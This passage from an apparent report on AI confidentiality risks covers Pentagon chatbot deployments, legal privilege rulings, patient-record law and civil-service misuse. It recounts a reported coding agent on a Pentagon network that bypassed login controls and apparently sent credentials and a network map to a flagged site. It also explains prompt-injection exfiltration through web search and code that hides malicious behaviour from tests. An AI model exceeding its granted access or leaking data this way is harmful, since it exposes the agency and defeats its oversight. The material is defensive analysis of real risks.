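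No heading in the provider guide covers language models. Assessors could test a chatbot for prompt injection or leaks of memorised text during a general penetration test, but a buyer can't tell from the Level 5 label whether they did. These guides date from January 2025, and Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026) refers to a newer edition of the cloud rules from December 2025.

### What the Pentagon has deployed

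The Pentagon's main AI service for staff, the website GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. The Department of War's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), described all the site's tools as certified for Level 5, "making them secure for operational use". On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, also at Level 5. By then more than 1.7 million people had used the site, according to MeriTalk.

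Staff have good reason to use the department's AI system. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch message, in which he told every member of the department to start using AI immediately and use it every day. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) likes Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wants staff to have the choice.

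The new assistants also store material. ChatGPT Mil handles files, projects and customised chatbots, and Grok for Government offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" that record how a team works. An intruder who gained access to this storage could find much more than one day's prompts.

In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI promises to keep the data inside the government environment and not to train its "public or commercial models" on it. Fortune (2026) describes the promise more broadly, as a commitment not to train OpenAI's models on the data at all. OpenAI's own wording seems to allow training a model that only the government uses, which could then memorise the data. An agency that wants the broader promise should put it in the contract.

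#### Classified networks

Much less is public about commercial models on classified networks. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* reports that Google has signed a deal to supply models for classified work. According to people with knowledge of the deal, the Pentagon may use them for "any lawful governmental purpose". *Army asks missile makers to hack their own weapons*, a weak source because it is an unsigned news summary, reports agreements covering Impact Levels 6 and 7 with eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle. DISA's cloud guides stop at Level 6, and other policies cover anything above Secret.

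The software company Palantir has won contracts to build a secure environment in which officials can ask models about classified topics without sending the information back to the developers. But developers may still have staff working inside an agency. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) to guide the use of its Mythos model and customise models for particular tasks. An agency with a similar arrangement should restrict those engineers' access to information as carefully as it restricts its own staff's access.

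#### AI that decides what is secret

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI for classifying information. Lawrence and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, report that a small deployment of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) will begin within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single official reference for original classification decisions, the first decisions about whether and how far to restrict particular information. Specially designated officials have traditionally made these decisions.

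In an August notice, the Air Force said that hundreds of such officials currently use outdated programs, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

#### Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate, roughly equivalent to the NSA, has disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic since May 2026, for training and software licences. Poulson also reports that Australia's Office of National Intelligence has had a relationship with Anthropic since at least November 2023. The contracts show that an allied intelligence agency is buying from the same developers, but they don't show whether it gives Claude classified material.

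### The alleged Claude agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor working for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a sensitive Pentagon system. The system runs on NIPRNet, holds controlled unclassified information and serves several intelligence agencies. WIRED's unnamed sources said the agent ran there for two months earlier that year before anyone identified it.

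*A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) relays the sources' account. The contractor gave the agent their login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf. It also had to use the internet, and in doing so appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

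WIRED did not name the website. NIST had flagged it as high risk because of a flaw that could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. IBTimes UK notes that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

Accenture rejects the allegations. It told WIRED that they were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who investigated or whether it denies that the agent was connected and sent data out. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems. Nothing in the reporting shows that anyone stole classified information or reached SIPRNet or JWICS.

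The later articles all rest on WIRED's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the loss of login credentials as confirmed, a stronger claim than the "appears to have sent" in the other accounts. The allegation is specific enough for the Pentagon to check against its network records, but the Pentagon has not published any of those records.

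If the account is accurate, the data probably went to other places besides the outside website. A coding agent puts the files it reads into prompts, and a personal Claude Code account would normally send those prompts to servers outside the Pentagon's network. The agent could therefore have disclosed restricted material to Anthropic even while doing exactly what the contractor asked.

The contractor could change a stolen password quickly, but a network map stays useful until someone rebuilds the network. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, said that a map could help an attacker find important systems and understand how they connect.

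### The case for deployment

The case for giving staff access to approved models depends on three premises: the accredited boundary contains the data, the model cannot send it out, and users are authorised to see whatever the model returns. If all three are true, a restricted report should be about as safe in GenAI.mil as in the Pentagon's own file storage.

#### The accredited boundary holds the data

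GenAI.mil avoids several of the failures that exposed commercial customers' prompts. For example, staff don't buy access from the cheapest reseller, and the service isn't open to the public. Its security boundary still depends on ordinary software and the people who maintain it.

In November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform (Reuters account in Global News, *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*). The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. One source said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud that administrators use to manage the rest. Reuters could not establish whether they took data, and the Air Force would not confirm the breach. The discovery of the breach also blocked updates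 to applications on the platform, including security fixes.

The account doesn't link Cloud One to GenAI.mil or state its Impact Level, but it suggests that intruders can get deep into a large military cloud run by established companies, and that the damage can continue after someone finds them.

Support staff can be another weakness. In July 2025, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems for nearly a decade. US citizens with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervised the engineers. Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether the work was harmless, and one said, "we really can't tell". ProPublica identified a serious opportunity for spying but no known theft. After the report, Microsoft said it had stopped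 using engineers in China for this work.

Classified networks also have software flaws. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says* reports that the NSA's internal classified network went offline in November 2026 during urgent repairs to flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites.

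The first premise is probably true on most days. But if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users saved one document a month, the site would gain about 20 million documents a year, and a single intrusion could expose a large share of them.

#### The model cannot send the data out

This premise is least certain for Gemini for Government. According to the launch announcement, the product checks its answers against Google Search. This requires sending a search query, which can contain details from the conversation. If an analyst asks whether a restricted report is right about a supplier of missile parts, a query that names both the supplier and the missile could reveal the connection that made the report sensitive. The announcement doesn't explain who can read these queries, or whether software removes restricted details before sending them.

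Web search also brings text written by strangers into the prompt. Gemini could then have all three things that data theft by prompt injection requires: private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Google may have blocked the third with filters or a separate search system. An agency can test this by giving Gemini a decoy report that contains an invented code name and checking whether the name appears in any outgoing search query.

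ChatGPT Mil is harder to assess because its features are still changing. The Department of War described a service centred on chat, files, projects and customised chatbots, with more features to follow. If a new feature can open web pages or send messages, the tests that OpenAI passed before it was added are no longer enough to show that the service is secure. DISA's guide has a section on controlling changes to approved services, which gives assessors a chance to repeat the tests.

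The network's gateways are a second line of defence. DISA requires military customers to use Pentagon infrastructure that includes Cloud Access Points, which are gateways between military networks and commercial clouds. In the alleged Claude incident, however, an agent on NIPRNet apparently sent passwords to a flagged site. If that happened, the network's defences failed to stop a program using an administrator's valid login, so it would be unwise to rely on them to stop a deceived assistant.

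#### Users are entitled to what the model returns

An expert quoted in *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) thinks a well-designed system carries very little risk of classified data reaching the internet or OpenAI. He worries more about leaks within the department, such as a model revealing an operative's name to a part of the department with no right to it. Separate models or retrieval with strict permissions would address this problem, since a single set of weights can't keep information separate for different users.

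Checking a user's permission for each file does not protect information that is classified only when files are combined. Suppose one file shows that a ship has ordered fuel for Thursday, a second shows that its crew's leave ends on Wednesday, and a third shows a booking at a foreign port nine days later. An analyst may be cleared to open all three, but together they reveal when the ship will sail and where it is going, which may be classified. An AI assistant that retrieves the files can state those plans in its answer, and the application's checks would not detect a problem because the analyst has permission to open each file.

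People could always combine files like this, but it took time and usually some idea of what to look for. An assistant makes it quick, and an analyst may do it accidentally by asking an ordinary question such as "What is happening with this ship?" The answer would be classified information on a system approved only for unclassified work. The analyst might not recognise it as classified, and could put it in a report that goes to thousands of people.

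According to Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Pentagon officials have said that a model could combine unclassified information from its training data and unintentionally produce classified information. To test for this, security officers could write questions about planned operations, give the model only unclassified files, and judge whether its answers should be classified. They would need to do this on a classified system, because the model's answers could be classified.

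ACME might help with this problem if it can recognise sensitive combinations, but it could also make it worse. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that the memo's concerns about over-classification were justified, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify information faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from separately declassified facts. If software processed the whole 140-million-page backlog and classified one page in 1,000 at too low a level, it would under-protect 140,000 pages.

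Human officials misclassify documents too, so the pilot should compare the software with them on the same documents. It should count under-classification separately, because overall accuracy could improve even if these dangerous errors became more common, as long as harmless errors fell by more. As with the traffic classifiers, showing that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 documents would take about 30,000 documents without one, and a small deployment may not process that many.

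#### Code that moves to classified networks

The three premises are about what happens to text, but the alleged agent also wrote code. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) repeats WIRED's report that the Pentagon often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that code could work normally on NIPRNet but "do something malicious and undisclosed" on SIPRNet.

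A program can hide malicious behaviour from tests by checking where it is running. It might behave normally until it finds a server name that exists only on the classified network, so tests on the unclassified NIPRNet would find nothing wrong. The air gap would stop the program from contacting an outside server, but it could still change records, weaken access controls, or copy secrets into a file that someone might later move to an unclassified network.

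Nobody has reported that the agent's code was malicious or that it reached a classified network. But if WIRED's account is right, the Pentagon should find every change made under the contractor's login during those two months and trace each one into any system that later used it. Someone other than the original contractor should review the code and test it on an isolated network that imitates the classified one. This is normal practice for code from an untrusted source, but it is easy to overlook here because the agent's work would appear in the records under a trusted contractor's name.

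### Bans and personal accounts

Cody argues that the largest risk is a gradual loss of discipline. He cites research finding that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or questionnaires. A soldier who uses a chatbot every day may become less careful about what they put in it, and Cody doubts that training can keep millions of people careful for years. Wider use also gives an adversary more logins, saved projects and connections to attack.

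The argument is plausible, but his evidence is limited. People may tell a chatbot more about themselves without becoming careless with marked documents. Another of his examples, players who posted restricted military documents on forums for the video game War Thunder, shows that people leak documents without AI. He accepts that the rollout has not yet caused a catastrophic breach.

The usual reply is that staff without an approved chatbot will use personal accounts, where the Pentagon can't see the prompts or control how long a provider keeps them. The Samsung engineers who pasted source code into ChatGPT show that employees will do this when it saves them work. For a restricted report, a Level 5 service is clearly safer than a consumer account.

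The alleged NIPRNet incident is weaker support for this reply than it first appears. It involved a personal account and a tool that the Pentagon has barred, but GenAI.mil had opened before 2026, and its launch announcement promised access to contractors as well as staff. If WIRED's account is right, an approved service did not prevent the use of an unapproved one. A chatbot for planning and paperwork would not have fully replaced the agent that the contractor reportedly wanted for writing code and setting up servers.

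The bar on Claude followed a dispute over usage restrictions and had little to do with leaks. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The reports don't state whether the agent's two months fell before or after the designation, so they can't show that the ban led the contractor to use a personal account.

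The Pentagon has made exceptions to the ban for itself. Defense One (2026) reports that it continued to use Mythos, a model from a barred company, and that a senior official, Emil Michael, defended this by calling Mythos "a different product in some ways". Letting a few specialists use the model to find software flaws may be justified, but staff may take a ban less seriously when the reasons for it seem to change from one product to another.

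The Pentagon could find out whether approved tools reduce the use of personal accounts. Its gateways can record connections from NIPRNet to outside AI services, and analysts could compare the number of connections before and after each part of the department gained access to GenAI.mil. The count would not include work done on personal phones, but a large drop would support the reply to Cody.

Whatever the result, the Pentagon needs technical limits as well as a ban. It could block unapproved AI services at the network's edge, require a physical card for each administrative session so that a contractor can't hand a login to an agent, and limit how much any one login can change. It could also give programmers an approved coding agent with restricted tools. Without one, the people with the most powerful access will still have the strongest reason to bring their own.

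### Rules for securing AI in defence

Contractors already have duties that apply to AI tools. Clause 252.204-7012 of the US defence procurement rules requires covered contractors to report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours. WIRED's sources say that Accenture did not initially report the alleged NIPRNet incident and that its staff did not treat it as urgent. IBTimes UK cautions that nobody has publicly established whether the clause applied or Accenture broke it. The clause also requires contractors that put covered defence information in an outside cloud to use a service that meets federal security standards. An ordinary personal account would be very unlikely to qualify.

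Congress addressed AI-specific threats in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover prompt injection, data leakage, jailbreaks and model extraction, among other threats. Section 1513 ordered a security framework for contractors that supply AI. These requirements address weaknesses that the headings of the 2025 cloud guide don't mention, but the act doesn't specify how well a model must resist each attack.

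In May 2025, the NSA and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain also published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. They recommended encryption, access controls, and digital signatures that reveal whether someone has altered a dataset. They also advised that organisations should generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. That is a sensible minimum for a summary of one report, but it would leave the ship's sailing plan unclassified because each of the three files was.

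ISI's *Security Advisory* cites separate guidance on agents from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*. For an agency that already has agents, the most urgent step is probably to find out which logins they use. An agent acting under an employee's name can look like that employee in the system's records. If the agency takes two months to notice the agent, it can't report an incident within 72 hours.

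## Legal privilege, patient records and civil government data

Lawyers, doctors and civil servants also have duties of confidentiality, and they can breach them by using a model that works as intended. The law may treat sending text to a provider as disclosing it to an outsider, even if nobody at the company reads it. A court can order the provider to keep or hand over what a user typed.

### Attorney-client privilege and the Heppner ruling

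In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal communications with a lawyer that were made for legal advice and kept confidential. A client who shows them to an outsider usually gives up, or waives, the privilege. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a weak witness.

Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, learned in 2025 that prosecutors were investigating him over an alleged fraud of more than $150 million. He used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence and later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked him to do this. That November, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

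In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read documents containing the defendant's exchanges with Claude. He held that the documents weren't communications with a lawyer, because Claude is not one, and he considered this enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic stated in its privacy policy that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

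Heppner's purpose in using Claude was a closer question. His lawyers said he had used it for the purpose of talking to them, but they had not told him to use it, and users are told that Claude can't give formal legal advice. The documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to the lawyers. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

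Some of what Heppner typed had come from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This footnote may matter more to ordinary clients, because by the same reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot to have it explained could lose privilege over its contents.

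The ruling comes from one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. Rakoff also left open the possibility that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. In *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a survey of the cases, the law firm Katten doubts that his reasoning on confidentiality would apply to a lawyer's own research or to a confidential internal system. A business contract that banned training and disclosure would answer the objection to Anthropic's privacy policy, but not the objection that Claude isn't a lawyer.

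Zero data retention would not have helped Heppner, because the agents took the documents from his home. Getting records from the user seems to be common. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of a dozen legal proceedings in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records over two years. In many of them, investigators got the logs from users' devices rather than the AI company. The article also cites a DuckDuckGo survey in which 75% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that law enforcement can subpoena such conversations.

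### Rulings that protect preparation for a lawsuit

Several other trial courts have protected people's use of AI to prepare a case. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises four civil rulings, and *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* (National Law Review) describes a fifth, about an expert witness.

| Case and date in 2026 | Who used the AI tool | What the court protected | What the court did not protect |
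|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, 17 February | A defendant with lawyers, acting alone | Nothing | All the exchanges with Claude |
| *Warner*, 10 February | An employee without a lawyer | Her AI materials | No AI materials ordered produced |
| *Morgan*, 30 March | An employee without a lawyer | His preparation for the case | The name of any tool he used on confidential material |
| *Tate*, 3 June | A party in a commercial dispute, with lawyers | ChatGPT conversations about the case | Pages that were not real preparation, and a list of the evidence shared with ChatGPT |
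| *Assini*, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | Account records held by OpenAI | Anything a later court order might require |
| *Villanueva*, 29 September | An expert witness | Prompts, draft report and preparation for questioning | Case summaries that ChatGPT wrote |

The civil courts mostly relied on the rule for waiving work-product protection. A party normally loses this protection only by showing the material to an opponent, or by making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. OpenAI is not the opponent in an employment dispute, so using ChatGPT doesn't meet that test.

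Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, also disagreed with Rakoff about privacy. She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and that courts have still recognised people's privacy in stored email. A provider's collection of data therefore doesn't remove every expectation of confidentiality. She distinguished *Heppner* partly because the federal civil rules protect material a party prepares, whether or not a lawyer is involved. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone without a lawyer is their own advocate.

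In *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than their opponent, for his prompts and uploads about the case and the answers he received. Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena, largely by quoting *Morgan* and calling its reasoning persuasive.

According to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026), the four civil rulings concern work product, and most involved people representing themselves. None held that a conversation with a chatbot has attorney-client privilege, so Lee and colleagues' description of *Heppner* as the "lone outlier" is too strong on privilege. *Tate* comes closest to contradicting Rakoff, since the party had lawyers, but it applied a Texas rule that expressly protects material prepared "by or for a party". None of these decisions would protect a manager who asks a chatbot whether the law requires a product recall when no lawsuit is in prospect.

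Lawyers' own prompts have somewhat firmer protection. Katten describes two copyright cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, in which courts treated lawyers' prompts as work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. But the lawyers lost protection for the prompts and answers they had relied on in court filings.

Lawyers also hold other people's confidential material, including documents that the opposing side hands over under a court's confidentiality order. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting such material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited training on it, prohibited disclosing it to third parties except where essential to the service, and let the customer have it deleted. She accepted that this ruled out most free and cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A law firm could sensibly treat the same conditions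 as a minimum for its clients' files.

Deleting chats early to avoid these disputes is risky. According to Katten, US courts generally treat prompts and answers like emails, so a party with a duty to preserve evidence has to keep the relevant ones. A user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it for this purpose, even though the provider stores it.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

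A court can also override a company's promise to delete a user's chats, even in a case that doesn't involve the user. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025, the magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI preserve them all, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI didn't commit to doing so.

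On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

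According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep those of the users it covered.

Zero data retention did protect customers here, because OpenAI had never stored their text and so had nothing to preserve.

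OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that became public in October. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The company said in October that it was holding user data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it would not give it to the Times "at this time". The data probably starts in April because of the 30-day delay before deletion, which meant that chats deleted in mid-April would still have been on OpenAI's systems when Wang issued her order.

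The parties then disputed access to conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant chats. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited that ruling for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats that they "voluntarily disclosed" and that the platform keeps in its normal business.

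Removing names and addresses from a prompt may protect a person who asked for a recipe, but it protects much less if the prompt was a long account of an unusual injury at a small company, because a colleague could recognise the case from the details.

### Patient records

US health-privacy law depends on who holds the information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle identifiable patient information for them, called business associates. An AI company that summarises a hospital's letters is a business associate, and the hospital needs a written agreement with the company before sending it any letters.

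A business associate agreement limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches, impose the same terms on its subcontractors, and, if feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. Under federal guidance on cloud services, a company that stores encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key to read them, so a provider can't avoid these duties by promising that its staff never look at the records.

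A doctor who pastes an identifiable letter into a chatbot without such an agreement has generally made an unlawful disclosure, even if the provider deletes it immediately. The doctor can avoid this by first removing the identifying details, but deleting the patient's name is not enough. HIPAA's simpler method requires removing 18 kinds of detail, including telephone numbers, record numbers and most dates more precise than a year.

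As of early 2026, OpenAI offered business associate agreements for its API and for some versions of ChatGPT for organisations, but not for consumer accounts. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered them for AI services on their clouds. An agreement may exclude some features, so a hospital has to check that each feature it uses is covered. The agreement makes it lawful to share patient records with the provider, but doesn't stop the provider from making a mistake with them.

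Serviceaide, which sells AI software for support desks, left a database of patient information from Catholic Health, a hospital group in Buffalo, New York, open to the internet from 19 September to 5 November 2024. The company reported to the US health department that the exposure affected 483,126 people. It found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out. As in the DeepSeek case, the data was exposed through a database and not through a model.

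HIPAA usually doesn't protect a patient who types their own symptoms into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's provider is not working for a hospital or insurer. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover this case, because it applies to most organisations that handle people's data. It also gives health information extra protection. A European hospital that sends patient data to an AI provider needs a specific legal ground for using the data, a contract with the provider, and further safeguards if the data goes to a country without equivalent protection.

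In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters may therefore have to protect the weights as patient data.

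### Restricted documents at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the US government's civilian networks. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The report relied on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", meaning they were sensitive and not for public release.

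The department blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but Gottumukkala had an exception. According to Politico's sources, automated security alerts flagged the uploads in August, and senior officials reviewed whether they had caused any harm. CISA confirmed that he had permission to use ChatGPT and called the use short-term and limited. It said he last used it in mid-July, which is hard to reconcile with uploads in August. CISA did not make clear whether the exception allowed him to upload marked documents.

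No public evidence shows that an outsider obtained the files. But Wang's order was in force throughout, so if Gottumukkala used one of the consumer plans it covered, OpenAI would have had to keep the conversations even if he deleted them the same day.

### Rules for civil servants

The information commissioner for the Australian state of Victoria, who regulates privacy in the public sector, has told public bodies to make sure staff do not put personal information into ChatGPT.

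In 2024, the commissioner published an investigation into a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court. The worker had entered a child's personal information and details of the risks the child faced. The commissioner treated this as a disclosure to OpenAI, an overseas company, which put the information outside the department's control. No one had hacked either organisation. The court report also played down a risk to the child, so the harm went beyond confidentiality.

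Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13% of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Many may have only looked at it or asked harmless questions, so the figure is an upper limit on how many employees could have caused a breach through the website. The commissioner found the department's policies and training insufficient and ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools.

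A department can measure compliance better by scanning what staff upload, as CISA's alerts apparently did. The department then holds a record of staff prompts, which the public may be able to request. In March 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, from his department.
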